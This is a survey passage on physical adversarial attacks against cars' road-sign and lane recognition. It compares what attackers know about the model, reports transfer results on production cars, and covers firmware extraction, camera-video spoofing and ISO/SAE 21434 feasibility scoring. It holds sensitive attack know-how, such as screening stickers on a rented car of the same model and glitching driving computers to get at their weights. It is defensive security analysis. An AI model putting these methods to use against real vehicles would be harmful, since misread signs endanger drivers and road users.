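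## What the attacker must know about the recognition software

An attacker who can predict the camera's picture must still work out how the software will interpret it. Nearly every attack described so far therefore needs a recognition model to prepare with. The attacks differ in whose model they use and how much the attacker can learn from it.

### Four levels of knowledge

An attacker with the model's full parameters can calculate, for every pixel of a sticker at once, which change would bring the model closer to a mistake. *Rogue Signs* and the GhostStripe tests both assumed this level of access. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) make a bolder claim about where the parameters come from. They target a single neural network that drives a car from camera images, rather than a sign reader. The attacker drives in front of the victim with a screen on the back of the car, showing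 patterns that steer the victim to the attacker's chosen destination.

Sun and colleagues write in a note to their threat model that the attacker can obtain the weights "based on the car's make and model". Elsewhere they are more careful, and assume that the attacker infers the likely architecture from public information and has either the weights or "a representative model with similar behavior". Anyone can read the make and model off a car, and may be able to find out who supplied the software, but neither reveals the software's millions of weights. Sun and colleagues don't explain how the attacker would get them. They didn't have to do so themselves, because they attacked research models with published weights. For a production car, someone would have to extract the recognition model from the vehicle's computer.

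An oracle that returns confidence scores gives the attacker less information. The attacker submits an altered picture and, if the confidence in "stop" drops from, say, 95% to 80%, keeps the change and tries another. This works well when there are few things to adjust, such as the four in Sato and colleagues' infrared laser search. A printed pattern can have thousands of separately coloured dots, so trial and error takes many more queries.

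Someone who can see only the car's display gets at most one answer per drive past the sign, with no confidence score, so a pattern that nearly worked looks the same as one that had no effect. The display also reveals little about when the software recognized the sign. Wang and colleagues found that the three test cars that read speed limits all showed a new limit only once the car was about halfway past the sign.

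At the lowest level of knowledge, the attacker gets no feedback from the recognition software. In *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Jia and colleagues assume an attacker who knows neither the structure nor the parameters of the victim's recognition system and can't reach the car's internal networks, but can alter the sign. They say any knowledge of the car's camera or detector might make the attack easier. Wang and colleagues consider this lack of knowledge the most realistic assumption, because commercial systems are closed and there is no general method for reverse-engineering them.

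An attacker at this level usually prepares the attack on a surrogate model whose parameters they can fully access. Success depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the software in the car, and the attacker can't check this.

### Transfer between research models

Jia and colleagues used the YOLOv5 detector to prepare printed signs, then tested them outdoors on four other detectors at distances of up to 30 m. The table shows the share of frames in which each attack succeeded.

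| Attacker's goal | Faster R-CNN | SSD | RetinaNet | CenterNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the sign | 95.0% | 95.4% | 71.0% | 97.6% |
| Have it read as any other sign | 99.8% | 100% | 52.2% | 47.8% |
| Make a false sign appear | 54.7% | 28.2% | 11.9% | 19.7% |
| Have it read as one chosen sign | 58.6% | 46.4% | 2.0% | 0% |

They explain the gap between the upper and lower rows by what the pattern has to do. To hide a sign or cause any misreading, it only has to disrupt the features a model uses to recognise the sign. In the other two cases it has to imitate the features of a particular sign, and a pattern that looks like a speed limit of 60 to one network may not look like that to another. An attacker who doesn't know the software therefore loses the ability to choose the wrong answer before losing the ability to cause one, much like an attacker who doesn't know the camera.

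These figures probably overstate the attacker's chances. Jia and colleagues trained all five detectors on the same collection of Chinese road signs, so the surrogate differed from its targets in architecture but not in training data. A company that supplies carmakers is likely to train on its own pictures.

The infrared laser attacks transferred much less consistently. Those that Sato and colleagues prepared for a speed limit sign succeeded 100% of the time on three other architectures, while most of their transfers for a stop sign had a 0% success rate. Random aiming had also worked far more often on the speed limit sign than on the stop sign. If almost any spot works, a spot chosen for one model will also work on another, so the perfect transfer may have more to do with how easily these models misread a speed limit sign than with any weakness they share.

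In *Beyond Crash*, Sun and colleagues also tested whether patterns prepared on one version of an open driving model worked against two versions from another release. On four simulated routes, the victim followed the attacker's route for 79% to 100% of its length. The versions differ in some of their later layers but use the same type of network to process the image. The team describes the test as imitating a car that has had a software update, which is reasonable, but it provides little evidence about attacks on a car with unfamiliar software.

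### Early tests on one or two cars

The real test of an attack is whether it works on a commercial system, and for several years researchers tried only one or two cars at a time. Morgulis and colleagues at the automotive supplier Harman described the first successful attack of this kind in 2019 in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*. They did not know the architecture or weights of the car's recognition system and could see only its final output, which they recorded from the car's internal network.

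The researchers expected fewer than 5% of their signs to transfer, so they screened the signs first. They generated about 1,500 altered speed limit signs with their own classifiers, showed them on a television, photographed the screen from various positions and ran the photographs through a second classifier with a different architecture. About 100 signs fooled the second classifier in more than 90% of the views in which it read the unaltered sign correctly. The researchers picked some of these by hand, printed them at full size and put them up around a test track. The car then drove past at 30 to 70 km/h over several laps.

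In tests by Morgulis and colleagues, around 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those signs worked on almost every lap. That is a high rate for an unknown system, but the signs had already passed two rounds of selection. The researchers counted a sign as successful if the car displayed the wrong limit they had chosen, or if the recognition system froze for about a minute, which they hadn't expected. They counted a sign as a failure if the car ignored it, because they considered ignoring a manipulated sign a valid defence. Some of these results would have counted as successes in a test of attacks meant to hide signs.

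The security company McAfee used a car's display to improve its attack. *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes how McAfee's researchers prepared stickers on their own classifier and then tried them on two cars from 2016 with the same generation of Mobileye camera. The stickers worked almost at once. The researchers then removed them bit by bit while watching the display, and found that a single small piece of black tape was enough for the car to read 35 mph as 85 mph.

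That final version was much simpler than the team could have predicted from its own classifier, which was harder to fool and had needed several stickers in particular places. The display gave only one answer at a time, but the team could repeat the test as often as it liked, and this was enough to find a weakness specific to the car's system.

In one demonstration, a car began to speed up towards the false speed limit. Fortune (2020) reported that this required the driver-assistance function to come on as the car met the altered sign. It quoted one of the researchers calling real-world use of the attack "quite improbable" before cars are truly autonomous. The result also depended on the camera's generation. Mobileye told McAfee that its newer versions dealt with the problem, and a 2020 car with a newer camera did not appear susceptible.

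Jia and colleagues tested their signs on a car from 2021 that recognised only speed limits. The car showed the correct limit after passing the ordinary sign, but it did not do so with the hiding version or the version meant to cause any misreading. Jia and colleagues report no successful test of their other two attacks on the car. They later told Wang and colleagues that they had tried each attack on the car only once.

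### The same attacks on four production cars

By 2024, most of the published attacks tested on real cars had worked, but each on only one or two models. Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether such attacks would work on commercial cars in general. They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from best-selling brands in the United States, and tested hiding attacks on each.

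The researchers chose RP2, SIB and FTE (the attack by Jia and colleagues), the only three hiding attacks with stickers or posters that had already transferred between models in physical tests. They prepared each attack on two surrogates, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, for a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign, which made 12 altered signs. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limits, with one car reading both. There were therefore five pairings of car and sign, each with six altered versions, for a total of 30 combinations.

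The tests took place on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. For each combination, the car drove towards the sign three times at 5 mph (8 km/h), starting from beyond the distance at which it normally detected a sign. An attack failed if the car displayed the sign when the driver needed it. The cars recognised the unaltered signs in every run.

| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Combinations that fooled a production car |
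|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

Two combinations succeeded in all three runs, and the other 28 failed every time. Both successes used the stop sign on the same car, the one that could read both types of sign. None of the six altered speed limit signs fooled that car. The two successes came from different surrogates, so the results don't show that any one surrogate is a better choice.

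For these three attacks, success on research models was a poor guide to success on a commercial one. An attacker who had read the original papers would probably have picked FTE, which had by far the best record of transfer but was the only one of the three that never worked. Its 89.8% is the average of the four hiding results in the table above, all from detectors that shared their training data with the surrogate. RP2 had the worst record of transfer, yet it fooled one car every time.

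The drop from 51.6% to 6.67% is less dramatic than it looks, because the original papers mostly counted frames, whereas Wang and colleagues counted whole drives past the sign. An attack can hide a sign in half of all frames while the car still detects it at some point on every drive.

The study has other limits, some of which may have worked against the attacker. For safety, the car approached the sign at 5 mph. At that speed it takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 m, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so the software had far more opportunities to recognise the sign. None of the original attacks had public code, so the team rebuilt them from the papers and correspondence with the original researchers. On the original surrogates, the rebuilt RP2 and FTE came within three percentage points of their published success rates, and the rebuilt SIB exceeded its published rate (84.5% compared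 with 60.5%). The rebuilt versions may still differ from the originals in ways that affect transfer.

Three runs are also very few. An attack that worked 60% of the time would still fail all three in about 6% of cases. The team argues that more runs would probably give the same results, since nothing varied, and that 30 runs per sign would have taken so many hours that the light would have changed. It also reports that the overall rate of 6.67% is statistically significant, but that calculation treats the 30 combinations as independent, when many share a car or an altered sign. It is safest to conclude that these attacks generally fail on these cars, and that the success rate of any single combination remains uncertain.

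Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. To keep the cars anonymous, they named five possible models and added up the sales of all five brands, although they tested only four models. The estimate also assumes that each model represents everything its brand sells. The study is better treated as a test of four cars, twice as many as McAfee used.

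### How a car's memory changes the odds

While investigating the low success rate, Wang and colleagues found that most of the cars kept signs in memory. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars behaved in every run as if the sign were still there. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most, so the team concluded that these cars use spatial memorization.

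Suppose a car has $n$ separate moments at which it could detect and store a sign, and an attack succeeds at each with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chances of hiding a sign and of making a false one register are then:

$$P_{\text{hide}} = p^n \qquad\qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $n = 10$, these formulas give the earlier example's 35% chance of hiding a sign and near-certainty of registering a false one. The difference is even greater for a mediocre attack with $p = 0.5$, which hides a sign in about one attempt in a thousand but gets a false sign registered in about 999.

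Independence is a simplification. A car sees nearly the same picture from 20 m as from 19 m, so an attack that works at one moment will probably work at the next. If an attack always worked at every moment or at none, both probabilities would equal $p$. Real attacks are likely to fall between this extreme and full independence. Tests on real cars suggest strong dependence, at least between one drive and the next. In the four-car study, every combination either always worked or never did, and Morgulis and colleagues saw the same reactions on almost every lap.

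The metrics that Wang and colleagues propose take account of distance, which matters because many attacks work well from far away and badly close up, or the other way round. They divide the approach into $k$ segments and measure the share of frames in which the attack succeeds in each, here written $h_i$ for hiding and $a_i$ for appearing:

$$\text{SysHA}=\prod_{i=1}^{k} h_i^{\,d/(kvt)} \qquad\qquad \text{SysAA}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{k}(1-a_i)^{\,d/(kvt)}$$

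Here $d$ is the distance from which the car normally detects the sign, $v$ is its speed, and $t$ is the shortest time it needs to detect and store a sign. The car therefore gets $d/(vt)$ moments during the approach, and the exponent divides these equally among the segments. If the success rate is the same everywhere, the metrics reduce to the two formulas above. The metrics still multiply the probabilities for each moment as if the moments were independent.

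An attack that always works in one half of the approach and never in the other shows why the segments matter. Its success rate averaged over frames is 50%, but its success rate is 100% as an appearing attack and 0% as a hiding attack. The hiding attack fails because the car detects and stores the sign in the half where the attack doesn't work.

The team then remeasured the three hiding attacks on research models and scored them both ways. The first pair of columns gives the results when the attacker knew the model completely, and the second pair gives averages over six other models.

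| Attack | Known model, frames | Known model, SysHA | Other models, frames | Other models, SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Even full knowledge of the model didn't make RP2 or FTE effective by this measure. FTE hid the sign in only 3.1% of frames between 15 and 20 m, and one such gap is enough for the car to store the sign. Both attacks scored higher on the other models than on the known one. This is probably because the other models' scores are averaged, so an attack that works at every distance on one or two of them can score higher, even if it fails on the rest, than it does on a known model where it has a gap.

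The exact percentages depend heavily on $t$, which nobody outside the manufacturers knows. Wang and colleagues averaged over values from 0.05 seconds, about one frame, to one second. At 30 mph and a detection distance of 30 m, the car gets about 45 moments if $t$ is 0.05 seconds and about two if it is one second. Their tests showed only that one second is long enough. If the cars need most of that second, the true scores for hiding attacks are higher than those in the table.

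Scoring by whole drives instead of frames also favors appearing attacks, which make the software detect a false sign. With full knowledge of the model, SIB's hiding version succeeded in about three times as large a share of frames as its appearing version, but the appearing version succeeded in 87.6% of drives and the hiding version in 45.1%. On the other models, the appearing version succeeded in 64.2% of drives and the hiding version in 12.4%. The team found that an elaborate design meant to make a false sign work at more distances raised the share of successful frames by about 22 percentage points but hardly changed the score for whole drives, because the simpler version already scored 98.2%.

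Wang and colleagues acknowledge that altering attacks are harder to classify, because the result depends on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one. The rotating infrared display from the earlier sections mostly fooled models from 15 or 20 m but not from 5 m, so it might succeed against a car that keeps its first reading of a sign but fail against one that keeps its last.

Spatial memorization also only partly explains the results on the four cars. The only car that either attack fooled was one of the three with memorization, and the one car without it resisted all six altered stop signs. On that car, a brief display of the sign may have been enough to count as a failure for the attacker, but it is just as possible that the patterns didn't work on the car's software. Wang and colleagues call memorization "one potential major factor" and don't claim to have found the cause.

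### DiffSign and the appearing attack

If memory favours false signs, an appearing attack should work better on real cars, and the most recent test suggests that it does. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DiffSign, which uses a text-to-image generator to make designs that resemble graffiti or advertising but that a detector recognises as a road sign. Two of the researchers also worked on the four-car study.

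The attacker again has full access to a surrogate, YOLOv5, and none to the victim. Ma and colleagues used DiffSign to make a printed design meant to pass for a stop sign, and filmed it outdoors from up to 30 m away. Six other detectors reported a stop sign in 64% to 100% of frames, compared with 92% for the surrogate. Older attacks usually work best on the model they were made for. In a computer simulation, the appearing version of SIB, an older attack, fooled its surrogate in 98.6% of images but none of seven other detectors in more than about 20%. DiffSign averaged 82.7% across the same eight detectors in simulation, but its results were uneven there too. It fooled one detector in only 42% of images, although it had fooled the same detector almost every time outdoors.

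The team then drove two production cars of leading brands past its designs, ten times for each scenario, with the design either straight ahead or to the side. The designs were meant to make one car detect a 5 km/h speed limit and the other a sign warning of children crossing. An observer in the back seat watched the display. After each run, the team moved the car away to clear its memory, so that a success in one run couldn't carry over to the next. The false sign appeared in 97% of all runs.

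This is much stronger evidence of transfer to commercial software than any hiding attack has produced, but it comes from two cars and two types of sign. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this and write that the reasons for the transfer "remain poorly understood". In one experiment, they removed single features from the description of a stop sign that they gave the image generator. Without the lettering, the detector still found a stop sign in 82% of images, but only 19% of people recognised one. The detector found one in 62% of images without the usual shape and in 69% without the usual colour. This suggests that detectors rely more on shape and colour, while people rely more on the word. A design that keeps the features most detectors rely on and drops those people rely on could be expected to fool many different models, which may help explain the transfer.

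DiffSign's images look somewhat like signs, as might be expected. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the images contained a real sign, compared with 90% for an ordinary sign. Only 41% thought the images were likely to appear in daily life, so many people might find such a design odd even if they didn't take it for a sign.

Ma and colleagues also found that one successful moment is not always enough. In a driving simulator, DiffSign made the car stop in all ten runs, while older attacks that make a false sign appear never did. The simulated car detected SIB's false sign only from close by, when it was too late to react. A late detection is enough to mislead a car that displays a speed limit after passing the sign, but a false stop sign works only if the car detects it while there is still room to brake.

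### Why the results differ

Results on production cars range from almost complete failure to almost complete success, partly because the attackers had different goals. DiffSign needed to register only once per drive, whereas the attacks in the four-car study had to work throughout a slow approach. SIB's scores on unfamiliar models suggest, roughly, that the goal alone could make the difference between 12% and 64%.

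The studies also used different cars. McAfee's came from 2016 and had a camera that its maker had since improved, while the four-car study used models from 2023 and 2024. Newer software is not necessarily safer. DiffSign fooled two commercial systems in 2025, and one of the cars from 2023 or 2024 was more vulnerable to two of the attacks than most research models are. Wang and colleagues suggest that this maker may have tuned its software to avoid false alarms, or may still be using an older design because new ones take years to reach production, but they could not check either explanation. The signs also varied by country and type, from Chinese speed limits to American stop signs, and nobody has yet tried the same set of altered signs on the cars from all of these studies.

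Selection probably matters as much as any of this. Wang and colleagues printed one version of each attack for each surrogate and sign, and kept whatever result it gave. Morgulis and colleagues started with 1,500 candidates and printed only the most promising, and McAfee kept adjusting its stickers as it tested them on the target car. One success on one car is also easier to publish than one failure, so the early published results may overstate how well the attacks worked.

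The visible display also helps an attacker by letting them select a sign that works. Going by the four-car study, someone who puts up one altered sign without any feedback has about a one in fifteen chance of fooling a given car. Suppose instead that the attacker can rent a car of the same model and that each screened sign has a 40% chance of fooling it, as in the test by Morgulis and colleagues. The probability of finding at least one that works in five tries is then $1-0.6^5$, or about 92%. The true figure would be lower if the signs tend to fail together, as all six did on three of the four cars. The attacker would not need to see a confidence score or any of the car's code to find a working sign. They would need access to the right model of car and a private place to test it, and the victim's car might have different software.

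## What changes when an attacker can reach firmware, the car's network or recorded images

An attacker who rents a car of the right model can watch its display, and one who buys the car can also open it up and spend months studying its computers. The usual assumption of "no firmware access" therefore rules out less than it seems to.

An outside attacker has, by definition, no access to the victim's software, but threat models rarely specify whether this also rules out studying an identical copy in another car before the attack. Manufacturers normally install the same recognition software in every car with the same hardware and software version, so an attacker who has studied a car of the same model may know the program in the victim's car without ever having been near it.

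Some of what an attacker learns from one car doesn't apply to another. Each car has its own stored recordings, some unique cryptographic keys, and its own exposure time as it passes the sign. The victim's car may also have an update that the attacker's car lacks.

### What researchers have extracted from cars and their computers

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes a production car's driver-assistance computer in unusual detail. The lab's researchers had root access to the computer in their own Tesla Model S, which gave them full control of it. In 2018 they had shown that they could gain such access remotely on an earlier software version. Tesla had not encrypted the firmware, so they could read the programs that handled the camera images.

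The researchers learned the size and format of the raw images, how the software compressed the brightness range before passing them to the neural network, and which cameras were used for which tasks. Manuals and teardowns leave out most of this. Even so, the researchers weren't certain which image sensor the car had, and consulted the datasheet of one they thought was similar.

Even with root access, the researchers treated the network as a black box because some of its layers were private components in compiled form. They used the car as an oracle, replacing the camera image with their own and reading the result. Each query took at least a second, which ruled out methods that need a great many queries. For the network that detects rain on the windscreen, their search raised the score from 0.01 to 0.82 with changes to the image that people could hardly see. They couldn't reproduce this outside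 the car, because nobody can set every pixel of a real scene. Instead, they showed patterns on a television in front of the car, used the car's network to score them, and eventually got the wipers to start with no water on the windscreen.

The researchers also tried to hide a real lane marking from the car, but this took patches so conspicuous that a driver would probably notice them. They needed only a few small stickers to create a false lane, which led the car towards oncoming traffic in its automatic steering mode. They suspect that Tesla had trained the network on many broken and covered markings, which would make it good at finding lanes from little evidence. Hiding a real road sign is also harder than making a car see a false one.

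The researchers needed root access to their own car to prepare the wiper and lane attacks, but neither attack requires root access to the victim's car.

Tesla objected that both attacks were unrealistic. In replies that Tencent Keen Security Lab published, it said that drivers don't normally meet a television in front of the windscreen and can override the steering at any time. Tesla also said that it had fixed the main vulnerability in 2017 and 2018, before the lab reported this research. The lab says that it used the flaw to get root access in version 2018.6.1 and that Tesla fixed it in version 2018.24.

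Jing and colleagues used the same car model, hardware and software version (2018.6.1) for their 2021 lane study. They found a file describing the network's architecture, but still had to work out which of three front cameras supplied the images for lane detection. With that access, they could use a program to test markings on stored images instead of repeatedly sticking them to the ground. Some of the best markings it found were only a centimetre wide. The software was about three years old by the time the study came out, and the markings might not have worked on an updated car.

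Software updates are less effective against an attacker who has the car's computer on a workbench. In slides for the 2023 Black Hat security conference, researchers from the Technical University of Berlin noted that earlier Tesla hacks relied on software flaws, which the company can fix remotely. They instead disturbed a chip's power supply to cause an error during a security check. In December 2023, they told the annual congress of CCC, a German hacker association, that they had used this method to gain root access to Tesla's driving computer and could extract arbitrary code and user data.

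This work took a laboratory and, according to the test equipment maker Keysight (2024), countless hours of experiments and laborious reverse engineering. Encryption still kept some of the data out of reach. Keysight also called the basic method "not groundbreaking", and a well-equipped team could probably repeat the work, though a casual vandal could not.

The Berlin researchers later tried the next generation of the computer, which Tesla introduced in 2023. *Glitching AP4*, by Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, reports that largely the same attack worked. It succeeded about once in 206 attempts, or roughly every six seconds, though they measured this on only one chip. Tesla encrypts this computer's storage and neural network weights, and the decrypted weights never leave a protected part of the chip's memory. But the researchers list the weights' encryption key among the things an attacker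 can extract. They also conclude that the window for outside analysis "is closing".

For one manufacturer, the Berlin work suggests how an attacker could get the weights that Sun and colleagues assumed were available. But the attacker would need the computer itself, specialist skills and a lot of time.

Tesla's 2018 fix still blocks the old software route into the hardware generation that the Tencent lab and Jing and colleagues studied, but someone with physical access to one of these computers now has another. *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain* (Katze, 2025) presents a flaw in a chip that Tesla used in that generation. The flaw is in code built permanently into the chip, so no update can remove it.

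Attackers may learn something about a model without reading firmware. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), a survey of attacks that exploit heat and power use, cites an experiment in which researchers reconstructed a network's structure from power readings with a score of 99.75%. They recovered the architecture and settings but not the weights, so an attacker could choose a better surrogate but would still have to train it.

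Some driver-assistance systems, such as Openpilot, have public code, so an attacker doesn't need to extract it. In 2023, *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* reported that Openpilot had more than 10,000 active users and supported over 250 car models.

Nearly all the extraction work on production cars concerns Tesla, and the Tencent lab and Jing and colleagues attacked the wipers and lane detection rather than sign recognition. The work shows that outsiders can get into a closed driving computer, but not how hard this would be with other manufacturers' cameras or whether that access would help much in an attack on sign recognition.

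### Old recordings and live views

The assumption that an attacker has no captured images also rules out both recordings of past drives and a live view from the camera. Recordings show how a sign looks through a particular kind of camera in different light. A live view would also show the current exposure and whether the attack was working.

Recordings are fairly easy to get from one's own car. According to Tesla's *Dashcam and Sentry Mode*, a section of an owner's manual, the driver can save the most recent ten minutes of video to a USB drive. An attacker with the same model as the victim could drive past a sign and study the recording at home. This would be a better guide to what the victim's camera would record than pictures from an unrelated camera, although the saved video isn't the raw image that the neural network receives.

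Recordings from customers' cars have also reached people the owners didn't expect to see them. In *Tesla workers shared sensitive images recorded by customer cars* (2023), a Reuters investigation carried by The Star, nine former employees said that groups of staff had shared customers' recordings on an internal messaging system between 2019 and 2022. According to IAPP's *Former Tesla employees allegedly circulated videos of customers captured by their vehicle* (2023), Tesla's privacy notice described camera recordings as anonymous, but several former employees said a company program could show where a video was taken. An insider with that access, or an attacker helped by one, might be able to find many views of a particular sign recorded by the kind of camera under attack.

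The larger known leak involved dashcams that drivers add themselves. In September 2025, 404 Media's *This Company Turns Dashcams into ‘Virtual CCTV Cameras.’ Then Hackers Got In* reported that a hacker had reached a database containing terabytes of recorded video from customers of the dashcam company Nexar. Malwarebytes' *Nexar dashcam video database hacked* (2025) explains that Nexar's products automatically upload critical incidents to the cloud and also offer remote streaming.

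An attacker may be able to get images directly from a dashcam, without going through the cloud. Kaspersky's *Botnets on wheels* describes research from Singapore, presented in 2025, on about two dozen dashcam models. The researchers found that someone nearby could download stored video from many of them, and estimated that a single program could compromise roughly a quarter of the dashcams in a real city. Some models also provide a live feed, so an intruder could in principle watch the road through the camera as the car moves.

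A dashcam is separate from the camera that reads road signs for the car. It has its own lens, sensor, filter and exposure, so its video doesn't show how an infrared spot would look to the driving camera behind the same windscreen. But its recordings include times and locations, which an attacker could use to work out when a particular driver usually passes a particular sign.

Stolen equipment can also hold old images. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Former Secret Service cybercrime expert weighs in on privacy*, reported that hackers had extracted 1.6 million images from a stolen roadside number-plate camera, apparently without breaching the company's cloud network. Driving computers usually store much less video, but the Berlin researchers recovered fragments from the one they studied. An attacker who steals a victim's driving computer to get such images also removes it from the car they want to attack.

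A live view through the driving cameras is much harder to get. Tesla owners can look through them remotely, but only while the car is parked, so even someone who took over an owner's account would lose the view when the car drove off. Tesla's *Vehicle Safety and Security Features* says that the connection is end-to-end encrypted and that Tesla itself can't access it. *Sentry Mode*, from another Tesla manual, adds that the picture quality depends on the network connection.

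None of these incidents let anyone see live video from the driving camera of a stranger's moving car. An attacker can sometimes watch how the car behaves instead. Sun and colleagues assume an attacker who drives in front of the victim and has no access to its live outputs or planned route. A camera on the attacking car monitors the victim's movements, and a program adjusts the pattern on the screen in response. In simulation, this diverted the victim to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes. An attacker beside a road sign, however, can watch each passing car for only a few seconds, and the driver's reaction may hide what the software recognised.

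### Adding a false sign to the video

An attacker who can reach the link between the camera and the recognition software doesn't need a real sign. *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (Peri and Wool, 2024) describes an attacker who never touches the car or puts anything at the roadside but, unlike an outside attacker, has broken into one of the car's computers and can alter the video on its internal network. To steal the car or its cargo, the attacker inserts a stop sign or a red light into the video so that the car's software will brake and bring it to a safe stop.

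This attacker can set every pixel, so the camera's filter and exposure no longer matter. The attacker also sees the camera's images almost as they arrive. Peri and Wool assume the attacker can't capture and alter the current frame before it reaches the software, so the attacker builds the false image from the previous frame.

The researchers tested the attack on an ordinary passenger car fitted with a research camera and a computer running experimental driving software. They replaced whole pictures, horizontal strips or a small area, and an object detector recognised the false signs and lights, sometimes with less than a tenth of the picture changed. They inferred how the car would react from the detector's output and didn't test a production system.

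Peri and Wool also looked for defences. Programs that checked the video for irregularities caught simple attacks but missed more careful ones. Changing the width of the requested picture slightly and at random for every frame worked better, because it distorted the inserted sign. The best attack against this defence had a 0.2% chance of showing a recognisable stop sign for 0.2 seconds, while stopping a car takes about 2.5 seconds.

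The attack depends on how the car is wired. Peri and Wool assume that the video travels over a shared network and that the software doesn't verify its source. In the Tesla that the Tencent lab examined, the cameras connected directly to the driving computer, and some other cars process the images inside the camera housing. In these cars, an attacker would have to take over the computer or the camera, which is much harder than joining a shared network.

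### When network access makes a roadside attack unnecessary

An attacker who can change the video has little reason to attack from the roadside with a laser, and one who can control the car directly has even less. The Tencent researchers steered their Tesla with a wireless gamepad, without restrictions when the car was parked and at high speed when adaptive cruise control was on.

An attacker who can steer a car or switch off its engine remotely doesn't need to know how it reads road signs. In 2025, researchers took control of a 2020 Nissan Leaf's functions over the internet, including the horn, door locks and steering, as CyberInsider reported. The same year, the security company Kaspersky presented an audit of another manufacturer's online services. A flaw in a contractor's application gave access to all of that manufacturer's connected cars, and attackers could have changed gear or switched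 off the engine while a car was moving, according to ohsem.me (2025).

Peri and Wool argue that using false images can still be easier than sending the car direct commands. Many cars have a gateway that separates the network for driving commands from more exposed ones, and stopping a car safely through direct commands requires detailed knowledge of its brakes, gears and engine. In the Leaf, however, weak filtering at the gateway let commands through, so which option is easier depends on the car.

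Combining network access with a roadside attack is most useful when the access is partial, since an intruder may be able to read data but not change it. If that data included the recognised signs, the attacker could use the victim's own car as an oracle and learn from each pass. GhostStripe2, which uses a flickering lamp and a sensor hidden in the car, needs only limited access of this kind.

Location data could also make other people less likely to notice an attack, because an attacker who knows when a particular car will arrive can light the sign for that car alone. A misread sign may also look like an ordinary software error, whereas malicious code in the car could leave evidence for investigators to find. That might appeal to someone who wants a crash to look accidental, though none of these studies tested how well investigators could distinguish an attack from an error.

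The published research best fits an attacker who has full access to their own car, uses it to develop a sticker or a light pattern, and then attacks other cars of the same model without any access to them. An attack developed by breaking into one car's computer can then work against every similar car that passes the sign, until an update changes how the software reacts.

### Which assumptions describe a real barrier

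A threat model may assume that an attacker lacks certain knowledge or access, either because real attackers can't get it or because the researchers want to show that the attack works without it. In the second case, an attacker who does have it may do better than the published results. The table applies this distinction to the things outside attackers are assumed to lack. Its judgements are based mostly on research into one manufacturer's cars.

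| What the attacker supposedly lacks | What a determined attacker might have instead | How to read the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The car's firmware | A copy from another car of the same model | A cautious minimum for a skilled team, but a real barrier for most people |
| The recognition model's weights | An oracle on the attacker's own car, or in some cases the key that protects the weights | A barrier that encryption is making higher |
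| Old images from the driving camera | Recordings from the attacker's own car | A cautious minimum |
| Live images from the victim's driving camera | The car's visible behaviour | A real barrier |
| The exposure time as the victim passes | An estimate from a similar car in similar light | A partial barrier |
| Access to the victim's internal network | Nothing equivalent | A real barrier for an outside attacker, but other attackers have overcome it in some cars |

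In the infrared laser studies, the attacker has access to neither the firmware nor the captured images. If the attacker can buy and analyse a car of the same model, only the lack of live images is clearly realistic. Firmware access would provide the oracle that the 2024 version of the attack already assumes, so granting that access might improve the published results less than expected.

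## Rating how feasible an attack is, and whether the attacker is realistic

A carmaker can't defend against every attack in the literature, so it has to decide, for example, whether a misleading sticker deserves more attention than a lamp that flickers in step with the camera. The car industry has a standard way to compare attacks, which assigns points for what the attacker needs, including knowledge.

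### How engineers score an attack

The method is part of ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for the electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. According to its introduction, the standard is meant to help engineers keep up with new technology and new attack methods (ISO/SAE, 2021).

The standard is voluntary, but UN Regulation 155 gives carmakers a strong reason to follow it. The regulation applies in the European Union and Japan, among other places, but not in the United States. It requires carmakers to have a cybersecurity management system and to deal with the risks to their vehicles. It binds only carmakers, but Oberti, Savino and colleagues point out that carmakers have to pass the requirements on to all their suppliers. *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination* (Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting, 2025) reports that companies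 throughout the supply chain are now asked for evidence that they follow ISO/SAE 21434.

An engineer who follows the standard rates how much harm an attack could do and how feasible it is, then combines the two into a risk value from 1 to 5. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) lists three permitted ways to rate feasibility. One uses a scoring system for software flaws, and another looks mainly at how close the attacker has to get. The third, attack potential, is the only one that asks what the attacker has to know. It adds up points for five things:

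- Elapsed time: how long it takes to find a weakness, develop the attack and carry it out.
- Expertise: how skilled the attacker must be.
- Knowledge of the item: how closely the manufacturer guards the information the attacker needs.
- Window of opportunity: how easily the attacker can get at the target, and for how long.
- Equipment: whether ordinary tools are enough or the attacker has to build special ones.

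More points mean a harder attack. The scores in the table come from *Systematic Risk Characterisation of Hardware Threats to Automotive Systems*, by Pickford, Attale and colleagues. The second scale for elapsed time comes from *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026).

| Factor | Scores |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time, three-year scale | Up to a week 0, a month 1, six months 4, three years 10, longer 19 |
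| Elapsed time, six-month scale | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
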